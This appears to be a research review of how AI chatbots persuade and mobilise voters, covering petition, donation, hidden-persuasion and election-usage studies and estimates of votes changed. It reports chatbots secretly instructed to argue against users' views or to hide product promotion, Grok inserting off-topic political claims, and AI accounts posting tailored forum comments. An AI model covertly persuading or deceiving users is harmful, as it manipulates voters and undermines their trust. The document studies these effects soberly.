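The first experiment tested 15 combinations of model and instruction, and the second compared eight strategies. The versions that raised support for a petition most did not also collect the most extra signatures, although they should have if changing people's minds is what gets them to act. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18 in the second, where 0 means they were unrelated and 1 means they rose together perfectly.

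In the second experiment, instructing the chatbot to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones raised it by 20.6. A chatbot that could choose freely among all the strategies raised it the most, by 23.7 points.

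One explanation is that persuasion and mobilisation affect mostly different people. Someone who already wants to protect trees has little room to become more favourable, so new facts hardly change her answer on a seven-point scale. But she may never have signed a petition about it, and a chatbot can get her to sign one by asking. The researchers found that the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition, while attitudes changed mainly among the others.

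The correlations are weak evidence. With only 15 data points for one and eight for the other, even a fairly strong relationship could produce correlations this low. Any pattern would also be hard to see because the strategies' effects on signing differed little, ranging from 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. And because the correlations compare versions of the chatbot rather than individuals, they don't show whether people who changed their minds were more likely to sign.

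Still, nearly all the earlier findings, including the value of factual claims, the ranking of models and AI's lead over debaters, are based on measures of attitudes rather than action. A campaign that used them to choose a chatbot might choose the wrong one for increasing turnout.

### Raising money for Save the Children

AI also beat human persuaders at getting people to give money. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants exchanged text messages with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. The AI had instructions to explain what an individual donation achieves.

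People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than those who had a neutral conversation, while people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1) arose partly because the share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and partly because donors gave larger amounts. As in the policy contests, the canvassers had to type, so the result does not show how they would have done in the street.

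About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was still detectable, and the difference between them was 1.4 pence (−2.2 to 5.0).

The charity kept the money from the first round. A donation or a signature counts as soon as a person gives it, even if they lose interest the next day. Voters usually can't act as soon as the conversation ends, though some could fill in a postal ballot that evening. For most of them, the second donation is therefore a better guide than the first to whether persuasion would affect their vote.

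### How close is a petition to a vote?

Petitions and donations are better evidence than a statement of intent, because people gave up something, even if only their email address or a few pence. But signing and donating are probably easier to influence than voting. The chatbot asked people to act, and they could do so immediately, within a paid survey. The money they donated came from a bonus they had only just received. Votes are secret, but a signature carries a name, so people who want to seem helpful have a reason to sign.

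There was also no rival petition competing for people's signatures. In a general election, most voters start with a party, and supporting one candidate means rejecting another. The choice between the petition's organisation and GiveWell is somewhat closer to that, although few people feel about GiveWell as they do about the other party. The effects on that choice were 11.3 percentage points in the first experiment and 6.1 in the second, compared with 12.8 and 19.7 for signing.

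Signing a petition is more like turning out to vote than like choosing a candidate, because campaigns for signatures and turnout both try to get people who already agree to act. But voting takes more effort than filling in a web form, and the chatbots in the election experiments had small or undetectable effects on how likely people said they were to vote. The petition experiments suggest that those chatbots may have used the wrong approach, since they mostly argued about candidates instead of helping supporters plan how to vote. No experiment covered here tested whether help with planning increases turnout in an election.

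### What is known about actual turnout

None of these experiments on candidates, petitions or donations checked whether participants voted. *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann, 2020) analysed a field experiment that did measure turnout, among users of Resistbot, a political chatbot older and simpler than today's LLM chatbots. A message reminding them to vote, with the locations and opening hours of polling stations, raised turnout in a 2019 election by 1.8 percentage points. Unpublished experiments that Resistbot ran in 2018 had found smaller increases. Resistbot provided the data and a small payment, but had no right to review the paper.

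An increase of 1.8 points is large enough to matter to a campaign. But these people had already chosen to use a political chatbot, and the message was a reminder that didn't argue for any candidate. The result shows that a chatbot can help to mobilise people, but it has no bearing on whether a chatbot can change who they vote for.

Two more recent studies tested LLM chatbots that inform voters without taking sides. *A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used the chatbot before the 2024 election reported a stronger intention to vote. Ash, Galletta and Opocher randomly gave Californians either a chatbot or an ordinary digital guide to the state's ballot measures, then surveyed them in the weeks around the same election. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions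 but had no clear effect on whether or how they said they had voted. The two results are compatible because intending to vote is easier than voting, and the second study compared the chatbot with another source of the same information.

Researchers could use American voter files to check which participants voted, but detecting a difference of 1 percentage point in turnout would take far larger experiments than the American one. To measure which candidates people voted for, they would have to randomise access to a persuasive chatbot by precinct, as Coppock, Green and Porter did with digital advertisements.

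## What happens when a chatbot slips persuasion into ordinary use?

In nearly all the experiments so far, researchers chose a political subject and paid people to discuss it. In everyday use, people choose what to ask a chatbot, so a company that wanted to influence them would have to work its arguments into conversations about other things. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began adding obviously out-of-place claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa to replies about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues tested a subtler approach, secretly instructing an assistant to raise a policy only where it fitted the conversation.

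Survey experiments could overstate or understate how much chatbots persuade people in everyday use. They guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place, which probably makes chatbots look more powerful than they are. But they usually test a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. People may trust an assistant they use every day, and that assistant can repeat an argument for weeks.

### An assistant with a secret instruction

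The team built its own chatbot platform, with web search, file uploads and voice conversations. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5, and people who already used another AI could import a summary of their preferences. In the summer of 2026, the team emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand (4,423) enrolled. Participants were more Democratic and more politically engaged than registered voters in general. For four weeks they all used the ordinary assistant, partly for paid tasks such as planning a trip, and their trust in it rose slightly.

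The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had a secret instruction to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income (UBI), which is regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. Another 1,106 kept the unmodified assistant. The remaining 632 also kept it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI as part of the final survey.

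The team chose UBI to give hidden persuasion a good chance of working. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians in both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and everyday questions about jobs, money or automation can lead to it. AI companies also have a plausible interest in the subject, since a non-profit chaired by OpenAI's chief executive has studied it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

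The assistant was instructed to explain what UBI is and add one or two sentences for or against it, at most once per conversation. Another model checked these additions, and the platform deleted any closing paragraph where the mention of UBI seemed forced. Participants could discuss any topic and earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

In the final survey, everyone answered three questions about UBI, had a short conversation with a separate chatbot, and answered the questions again. If someone was in the single-conversation group, the chatbot argued against their view of UBI. It talked to everyone else about autumn. The researchers used the first answers to measure the effect of the hidden persuasion and the second answers to measure the effect of the open persuasion.

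### Eight weeks against one conversation

The table shows how far each method moved people towards the side the chatbot argued for, compared with people exposed to neither kind of persuasion. The brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
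| Yes-or-no support for $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The single conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The hidden effect is statistically significant only because the team had registered a one-sided test in advance, and its interval just touches zero. In points, it is about as large as the effect of one presidential advertisement on ratings of a candidate in 2016. For the last row, the researchers counted support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote for it and every other answer, including a neutral one, as a vote against.

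There was no sign that the effect built up over time. Participants answered one of the UBI questions in each of seven weekly surveys, and none of these surveys showed a detectable difference between the people with the secretly instructed assistant and the others.

### Few arguments, and weak ones

The assistant had few chances to persuade. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden-persuasion group had seen it mention UBI. The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see a mention, so they added an economics story to each user's daily news page and suggested conversations about money and the economy on the home screen. They made these changes for all three groups to keep the comparison fair. By the end, 60% of the hidden-persuasion group had seen UBI mentioned at least once. The team estimates that reaching 60% without the changes would have taken another 11 weeks.

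Some of those mentions were not arguments. When the assistant was supposed to argue against UBI, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. It argued the side it was supposed to with about half of the people who answered the final survey.

That figure makes it possible to estimate the effect on the people who encountered such an argument. If the instruction made no difference to anyone else, the whole average effect of 0.034 SD must come from the 51% who did. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives roughly 0.07 SD (the researchers' figure is 0.068, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136), still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

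Limited reach therefore explains the smaller part of the tenfold gap. If the hidden arguments had been as persuasive as the open conversation, reaching half the group would have produced an average effect of about 0.18 SD. The rest of the gap exists because the arguments had little effect on the people who saw them.

The arguments were short and came up in conversations about something else. In a typical conversation where the assistant raised UBI, the sentences naming it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Hearing more of these arguments did not seem to change people's attitudes more. The researchers used people's conversations from the first four weeks, before the hidden persuasion began, to predict how often the assistant would have a chance to persuade each person. The third with the most predicted chances had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared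 with 0.78 in the third with the fewest, but their attitudes moved no further. Even 1.87 conversations in eight weeks is very few, so this doesn't show what a daily argument would do.

The models could persuade people. In a separate test on 1,000 paid survey participants, an open conversation about UBI moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. Secrecy alone doesn't explain the weak result either. The side experiment on social media also used a secret instruction, but the team paid people to discuss the subject. Its effect was about five times as large as the weak UBI result, although nine weeks later it had faded to 0.03 SD, too small to detect.

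The comparison somewhat favors the open conversation, because people answered the questions minutes after it, while some had met the hidden arguments weeks earlier. In other experiments, between a third and 60% of an effect remained after three weeks to a month. At that rate, the open conversation's 0.36 SD would shrink to between 0.12 and 0.22, still well above 0.068. The team had planned another survey four weeks later that could have tested this, but cancelled it because the hidden effect was so small. The open conversation was also a much more obvious attempt at persuasion, so some people may have shifted their answers to please the researchers.

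### What users noticed

Even this restrained persuasion made some users suspicious. Compared with people who used the unmodified assistant, those in the hidden-persuasion group agreed slightly more that it felt biased (by 0.12 SD) and that it was trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (by 0.11 SD each). Each difference is a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale and is barely statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

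Their behaviour did not change detectably. They sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the assistant about as much. But they were paid to use it, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary customers would have left.

A company could argue more forcefully, but people would be more likely to notice. Participants rated the openly persuasive conversation 1.55 SD higher than the one about autumn on how much it tried to persuade them. The team also took 437 messages that the assistant had answered with a mention of UBI and generated new replies under the openly persuasive instruction. A model trained to predict which replies users prefer scored the original, subtler replies higher in 67% of cases. The model only predicts preferences, so this is weak evidence about how real users would react.

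### What a determined company could do

The experiment probably made hidden persuasion look more effective than it would be in an election. UBI was an easy subject for persuasion because most voters know far less about it than about their party's candidate. The researchers also paid people to use the assistant and steered them towards economic topics, whereas people seldom talk to chatbots about elections.

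Other features of the experiment may have made the persuasion look weaker. The instruction limited the assistant to a sentence or two, and a company willing to risk detection could allow more. A company could also influence which sources its model cites, or train the model to persuade, which made open models more persuasive in the British experiments. The company would have years to gain people's trust, and its users would not have read a consent form warning that they might see persuasive messages.

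The experiment didn't involve a candidate or measure votes. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election, which is plausible given how little late campaigning changes votes for president. But the interval around the 1 pp estimate runs up to 3.7 pp, so the true effect on UBI could be several times larger. A company might also make its chatbot favour one party across many subjects, which would give it far more chances to persuade than a single policy does. Outside auditors would find this easier to detect, because it would change the chatbot's answers to many questions.

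### When the user has already raised the subject

Hidden persuasion looks stronger when people come to a chatbot with a decision to make. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book to keep, and secretly picked a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored". 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book when an ordinary search page ranked those books near the top. The share was 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote them, and 40.7% with a chatbot that was also instructed to hide the promotion. Only 14.6% of people who used that second chatbot reported noticing any bias.

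Hiding the promotion therefore cut the chatbot's advantage over the search page by about half, but the remaining advantage was still large. A choice between unfamiliar books is much easier to influence than a choice between parties. The closest political equivalent is a voter asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar local race, where the chatbot could slant its answer without waiting for a chance to raise the subject.

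AI accounts can also seek out political arguments. In a field experiment that the researchers later discontinued, 34 AI accounts posted more than 1,500 comments in an online discussion forum over four months. They tailored replies to people's age, gender, ethnicity and politics, which they guessed from earlier posts. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses the tactics in those comments but does not measure whether they changed readers' views.

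### Chatbots that lean without being told to

A chatbot might also influence voters without any secret instruction if its ordinary answers favour one side. Early studies mostly used models that researchers had slanted. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side wrote posts closer to that side, and their own views moved towards it too. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), people talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which, and their decisions moved towards the model's side.

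Before Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential race, Potter, Lai and colleagues had 695 registered voters discuss his and Trump's policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4, which companies have since replaced (*Hidden Persuaders*, 2024). The researchers had not given the models a slant or told them to persuade anyone, but the models' answers tended to favour Biden. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after five exchanges, and Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4. Compared with 240 people who wrote down their political thoughts without using a chatbot, the increase was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model.

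The study's best-known result, that Biden's lead among participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, makes the effect look larger than it was. The researchers counted anyone who gave Biden more than 50 points as his voter and anyone at exactly 50 as undecided, so moving from 50 to 51 created a new Biden voter. The experiment also can't show that the models' slant caused the change, because the comparison group had no conversation with a chatbot. Potter and colleagues point out that other features of the conversations could have caused it.

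A newer experiment separates a model's own lean from deliberate persuasion. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) first had 43 models answer survey questions as if they were American voters. Every model they could place on a left-right scale fell on the Democratic side, but the models' positions varied from issue to issue. The team then asked 1,523 Americans for their opinions on proposals about guns, immigration, policing and taxes. Before answering, many discussed the proposal for three minutes with one of the most liberal or most conservative models on that issue.

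When the models talked naturally, people did not move towards the model's side (−0.2 percentage points, or pp). Secretly instructing the models to argue that side raised the effect by 10.6 pp. The natural conversations could still have had a small effect, since the top of the confidence interval is about 1.4 pp, judging by how the study's other odds ratios convert into percentage points. An effect of that size would be larger than that of a typical presidential advertisement.

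The effect may be weak partly because a model's survey answers are a poor guide to how it normally talks. Aldahoul and colleagues collected answers from six sets of models to 883 political questions that users had asked ChatGPT. A panel of three AI judges rated between 64% and 81% of each set's answers as neutral. The remaining answers were more often liberal than conservative, but most users would have seen no clear slant in any one reply.

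People may still change their minds in such conversations without following the model's lean. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to discuss policy proposals or travel with one of six leading models, none of which was instructed to persuade. People who discussed policy changed their answers by an average of about 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10. This figure counts movement in either direction, including the changes people make whenever they answer a question twice, so it isn't comparable with a treatment effect. But the average shifts tended to go in the same direction as in earlier deliberative polls, in which citizens read balanced material and discuss it with one another. The gap between Democrats and Republicans did not change detectably.

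A chatbot's political slant can also depend on the user. In the last four days before the 2026 midterm elections, researchers at Princeton sent the same political questions through the ChatGPT accounts of 160 people in five states. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's answers were 0.10 SD more favourable to the user's own party when it could draw on its memory of earlier conversations. It recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The results are preliminary, and AI judges rated the slant. Such a small slant seems more likely to reinforce a vote than to change it, but the study did not measure the effect on users.

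## How many voters does AI persuasion reach in a real election?

An argument can only change the votes of people who encounter it. Most of the experiments guaranteed an audience by paying people to discuss a chosen subject, but anyone trying to influence an election has to find an audience some other way. Even when Velez and colleagues paid people to use an assistant for eight weeks, only 60% of them encountered its hidden topic.

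Before the November 2026 US midterms, some voters asked chatbots about their ballots, and some campaigns used chatbots to text with voters. Covert influence operations could also use AI to write posts under false names. The best usage figures are for voters who asked a chatbot themselves, and usually nobody had told those chatbots to persuade them.

### Voters who ask a chatbot

In October 2026, 8% of American adults told the Pew Research Center that they were using chatbots for information about that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). The survey covered 5,273 adults (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). The country has roughly 270 million adults, so 8% is more than 20 million people. Most of these chatbot users had looked for information about candidates or issues.

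*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a higher figure from a May poll of 1,892 people, in which 15% of registered voters said they planned to get political information from chatbots. Registered voters are probably more interested in politics than other adults, and people don't always do what they plan. According to the same analysis, many more voters will probably see AI-written summaries when they search on Google, without having decided to consult an AI.

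AI companies can count conversations instead of asking people what they remember. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week with Claude, the company's chatbot. The table combines the results of that analysis with figures from Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

| Kind of conversation | Share of US Claude conversations, one week before mid-October | Share on Election Day |
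|---|---|---|
| Touches on politics, broadly defined | 5.75% | about 10% |
| About elections or voting | 0.51% | more than 5% |
| Asks whom or what to vote for | about 0.01% | not given |

The share of conversations about elections was about ten times as high on Election Day as in the earlier week. It had also risen before the 2024 presidential election. Anthropic found that election-related activity was under 0.5% of use overall and just over 1% in the final weeks before that election.

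Primaries have a similar but smaller effect. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), an outside analysis of data that Anthropic released, compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that voted later. In the states with May primaries, the share of conversations mainly about politics rose from about 0.4% in April to 0.5% in May, while it hardly changed in the others. The analysis estimates that a primary raised the share by about a fifth.

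### Why 8% of people can be 0.5% of conversations

The survey counts people and the company's data counts conversations, so their figures can differ by a factor of 16 without contradicting each other. Suppose 500 of 1,000 adults use a chatbot, and each has 30 conversations a month. If 80 of them ask one question each about the election that month, 8% of the adults have used a chatbot for election information, but only about 0.5% of the 15,000 conversations include a question about the election.

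The numbers in this example are invented. The real figures also differ because Pew asked about all chatbots, while Anthropic measured only its own chatbot, whose users may be unusual. Pew's question also covered everything people had done for that year's elections, not just one week. The share of people is more useful to a campaign or a regulator, because a voter who asks one question and acts on the answer matters as much as one who asks twenty.

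Similar numbers can also mislead when their definitions differ. The outside analysis found that about 0.5% of conversations in April and May were mainly about politics, and Anthropic found that about 0.5% in the later week concerned elections or voting. The match is a coincidence, because the first category includes public records and leaves out conversations that only touch on politics.

### Information or advice

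Direct requests for a voting recommendation seem rare. Based on Anthropic's figures, users asked whom or what to vote for in about 1 in 50 conversations about elections. That estimate is rough because it rests on only about 25 conversations (0.01% of 250,000). In the spring data, 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation of any kind.

But a count of direct requests for a recommendation would miss voters who get something close to one without asking. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). ChatGPT told him it shouldn't tell him how to vote, then offered to compare the candidates using his own criteria. If a voter lists their priorities and gets back a table showing which candidate shares them, the table may largely settle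 their choice.

A chatbot may also become more direct as the conversation goes on. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles Democrat who wanted to keep a Republican out of the final round of the mayoral election. Claude first declined to advise her, but after she asked for links to progressive groups and for strategic options, it recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass, over another candidate on the left.

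Looking back at the midterms, Anthropic found that voters asked for this kind of help much more often with judicial races and ballot measures. Several voters also told NPR that they relied on chatbots for races with little news coverage. Ordinary campaigning also has its largest effects when voters know little and have no party label to guide them. A chatbot's answer could therefore influence voters more in a county judge's race than in a Senate race.

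The effect of such answers on votes is unknown. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that reinforces the way someone already leans, leaving them more confident without having learned much. If so, chatbots could change few votes even if many people consult them.

Some chatbot errors could affect an election without changing anyone's mind. For example, someone given the wrong registration deadline may be unable to vote. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong. When the States United Democracy Center (2026) asked ChatGPT and Google's AI common voter questions, the answers directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time.

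### Campaigns that text voters with AI

A campaign's chatbot works for one side, so its conversations are closer to those in the persuasion experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of midterm campaigns that gave an LLM approved material and instructions, then had it exchange text messages with voters. The systems recorded what voters cared about and sometimes tried to change their minds.

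One of the candidates was Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in a heavily Republican part of West Virginia. He told CBS News that he was "personally pretty against AI", and he had drafted a proposal to block data centres that lacked local support. He used the chatbots anyway because he thought they would help voters feel heard by his campaign.

According to CBS News, these systems can hold thousands of conversations in a day. That is the software's capacity, and reach also depends on how many voters answer. At 5,000 conversations a day, a campaign could talk to 50,000 voters in ten days if that many were willing to talk. Estimating reach would require both the response rate and the share of replies that turn into a real exchange, because a voter who only texts back "stop" has responded but hasn't heard an argument.

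The eight-week experiment enrolled fewer than one in a thousand of the voters it emailed. Campaigns should get a higher response rate, because answering a text is a much smaller commitment than joining a months-long study.

Firms that sell texting systems have a reason to publicise their best results, and some kinds of result would be weak evidence of persuasion. If 60% of the people who finish a conversation say they support the candidate, most of them may have supported her already. Vendors' success rates will remain unverified until campaigns publish randomised tests that count everyone they texted, including those who never replied.

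AI companies' rules may also limit this use. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits political advertisements on the company's platform and the use of its products for mass campaign messages for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. Campaigns may still use the products for tasks such as translation and internal briefings. A campaign could instead run an open model without the developer's permission, and special training can make even a small open model persuasive.

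### How people judge AI outreach

Voters' attitudes to AI outreach could also limit how many of them it reaches. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to judge a hypothetical contact from a campaign on an issue they considered very important. They randomly varied whether the contact was meant to inform or to persuade, and whether it came from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

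People in both countries found the chatbot's outreach less acceptable and less beneficial than the human's, and saw it as a greater threat to their freedom to form their own opinions. With the chatbot, they were also more inclined to avoid future contact from campaigns and thought less of the organisation responsible. Openly persuasive outreach did worse than outreach meant to inform on all five measures.

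Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people may resist persuasion because they feel that someone is trying to restrict their freedom to hold an opinion. People may object to AI, on the other hand, because they think a machine shouldn't take part in a political conversation when nobody can hold it to account for what it says.

The researchers conclude that AI persuasion may have trouble reaching people, but their evidence for this is less direct than it looks. They also asked people whether they would be willing to take part, and willingness is not among the five outcomes on which the chatbot did worse in both countries. A voter may disapprove of a campaign's chatbot and still answer it. Participants also judged a description that stated openly who was contacting them and why. A real text may be less clear about either, and people may react differently when they receive one.

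The effect on trust could still hurt a campaign. If a chatbot texts a million people and only a few thousand have a conversation with it, the others may notice the text and think less of the candidate. An experiment that measures only the people who talked to the chatbot would miss that loss.

### Covert influence operations

The reach of covert influence operations is even harder to measure. In the October analysis, Anthropic found that about 0.002% of American conversations with Claude, or at most about five of the 250,000, contained requests that broke its election rules. Even so few conversations could have reached many voters, because a single one can produce dozens of posts, and thousands of people can read each post on another platform. Anthropic argued after the 2024 elections that a chatbot itself is a poor tool for spreading messages because it talks to one person at a time.

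OpenAI prohibits people from using its products to interfere in elections, discourage voting or deceive others about where AI-generated content comes from. It has published regular reports on misuse since February 2024. But company reports can only cover operations that the company detects on its own systems, so they would not include an operator who runs an open model on private computers.

Even a complete list of fake accounts and posts would measure effort rather than influence, because many readers of such posts will be other fake accounts, people abroad or people who already agree. AI makes posts cheaper to write but doesn't give them an audience. Removing all political advertisements from Facebook feeds made no detectable difference to reported votes, so a modest number of extra posts would probably not have a large effect.

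### Votes changed among a million voters

Suppose Rivera's campaign runs a chatbot in a race with 1,000,000 voters, all of whom will vote for either Rivera or Novak. Of these voters, 5%, or 50,000 people, talk with the chatbot. The conversation leads a net 2% of them, or 1,000 people, to switch from Novak to Rivera. If a third of the switches last until election day, Rivera gains about 333 votes and Novak loses the same number, so the margin changes by about 667 votes, or 0.07 percentage points.

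The 2% is somewhat higher than one chatbot's effect on stated votes in the American experiment. The one-third is roughly the share of the change in candidate preference that lasted more than a month in that experiment. The 5% is a guess. None of these assumptions was measured in a real campaign. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Lasting switches | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
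| Original example | 333 | 667 |
| 0.5% of voters talk to the chatbot | 33 | 67 |
| 20% of voters talk to the chatbot | 1,333 | 2,667 |
| 1% of them switch | 167 | 333 |
| 5% of them switch | 833 | 1,667 |
| 14% of the switches last | 140 | 280 |
| All of the switches last | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Combining the three least favourable values gives 7 lasting switches, which change the margin by 14 votes. Combining the three most favourable gives 10,000 lasting switches, which change the margin by 20,000 votes, or 2 percentage points. The share of voters who talk to the chatbot contributes most to this range and has the least evidence behind it. It varies by a factor of 40, while the share who switch varies by a factor of 5 and the share of switches that last varies by a factor of about 7.

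The example assumes that the people who answer are typical voters, but Rivera's supporters may be more willing to chat with her chatbot, and it can't gain votes from people who already support her. Suppose the 2% came from a group in which half already supported her, so that 4% of the other half switched. If 80% of the people who answer are supporters, only 10,000 are not, and 4% of them switching makes 400 switches instead of 1,000. Once fading is included, the margin changes by about 267 votes.

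If the 333 people would otherwise have stayed at home instead of voting for Novak, the margin would change by only 333 votes.

### When the opponent does the same

If Novak's campaign runs an equally good chatbot that reaches as many people, he also gains 333 votes from Rivera. In all, 667 people change their votes, but the margin is unchanged. If his chatbot reaches 4% of voters instead of 5%, he gains 267 votes and loses 333, so the margin moves 133 votes in Rivera's favor, compared with 667 if only she had a chatbot.

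In a well-funded race, both sides can buy much the same technology, so a lasting advantage would have to come from better recruitment or a better chatbot. In a local race, one candidate may use a chatbot while the other has no campaign staff. The percentages in the example would also apply in a town of 10,000 voters, changing the margin by about 7 votes.

A chatbot company that secretly favoured Rivera would have a different advantage, because voters would come to it. If 8% of the million voters asked its chatbot about the race, too late for the effect to fade before they voted, and 2% of those switched from Novak to Rivera, she would gain 1,600 votes and the margin would change by 3,200. Novak's campaign couldn't answer the chatbot's messages because it wouldn't know about them.

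This estimate is generous to the company. The 8% in Pew's survey used chatbots from several companies and asked about many different contests, so one company would reach fewer people in any one race. In the ordinary conversations that Aldahoul and colleagues studied, people did not move towards the model's side, so the 2% would probably require a deliberate slant, which users or outside testers might notice. But the timing is realistic, because people asked many election questions on election day.

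### The cost of each vote

A campaign can combine reach, persuasion and spending into a cost per vote. In the original example, 50,000 conversations change the margin by 667 votes, or one vote for every 75 conversations. Allcott and colleagues estimated that $1,000 of presidential advertising on Facebook in 2020 produced about 14 net votes, or one for every $71. Rivera's campaign could spend up to about 95 cents per conversation without paying more than that per vote.

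Generating a few text messages with an LLM should cost much less than that. But the campaign also has to pay for every text that gets no answer. If 1 in 20 people has a conversation, the 95 cents must cover 20 opening messages, or a little under 5 cents each. If only 1 in 200 does, that falls to less than half a cent each.

The Facebook figure is an unreliable benchmark because its interval includes zero. The result also depends heavily on two-thirds of the switches fading. If Rivera's campaign held its conversations on the last weekend before the election and all the switches lasted, it would need only 25 conversations to change the margin by one vote, and could spend nearly $3 on each conversation.

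## How can researchers tell which voters are easier to persuade?

A campaign could lower its cost per vote by talking only to people it is likely to persuade. To find them, it has to distinguish between who already holds a view, who encounters a message, and who changes their mind after encountering it. Suppose 70% of retired voters and 40% of students support Rivera. The retired voters may have supported her for years, so her chatbot may have no more effect on them than on students. Students aren't necessarily easier to persuade either, even if they have most of the conversations with the chatbot. To measure how much the message changes each group's views, researchers have to assign it at random within both groups and compare the two treatment effects. If the effects differ, being retired is a moderator, a characteristic of voters that the size of a treatment effect varies with.

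### Receiving a message and accepting it

*Basic processes of "attitude change"*, a chapter of Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), treats attitude change as a shift in the balance of considerations a person has stored about an issue. A new argument can shift that balance only if the person receives it (encounters it and takes it in) and then accepts it. The chance that a message changes someone's mind is therefore the chance of receiving it multiplied by the chance of accepting it once received.

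Political awareness, meaning how closely people follow politics and how much they know about it, affects these two chances in opposite ways. Aware people receive more messages, but they also reject more of those that conflict with their values, because they are better at recognising the conflict. The table uses invented numbers for a message that conflicts with voters' values.

| Political awareness | Chance of receiving | Chance of accepting once received | Chance of changing in ordinary life | Chance of changing if everyone receives it |
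|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| High | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

In ordinary life, people with moderate political awareness change their views most, because they hear enough about politics to receive the message but don't know enough to reject it reliably. When a survey shows everyone the message, the least aware people change their views most, so a campaign that relied on the survey would target the people it has the most trouble reaching.

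Even in a survey, people may see a message without understanding it. If only 60% of the least aware group understood it, their chance of changing their minds would be 0.48, slightly below the middle group's 0.5.

The theory's predictions also depend on the campaign. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, explain that awareness should matter less when a message is intense and familiar, because even inattentive people receive it and can relate it to their values. The most persuadable voters may therefore differ between a presidential race and a race for county judge.

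Dobrzynska and Blais tested the theory using interviews with 3,609 voters over the 47 days of Canada's 1988 election campaign. A proposed free trade agreement with the United States dominated the campaign. The results supported the theory on reception, as 65% of the most aware third knew where the parties stood on ties with the United States, compared with 30% of the least aware third. But they did not support it on acceptance, because among people who knew the parties' positions, the most aware were no better than others at matching their opinion of the agreement to their party and general views.

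This was one election, and nobody randomised what voters heard. Dobrzynska and Blais also point out that the theory's predictions depend on how intense and familiar a message is, and researchers have no agreed way to measure either. The theory's defenders can therefore explain away results that don't fit by describing the campaign differently.

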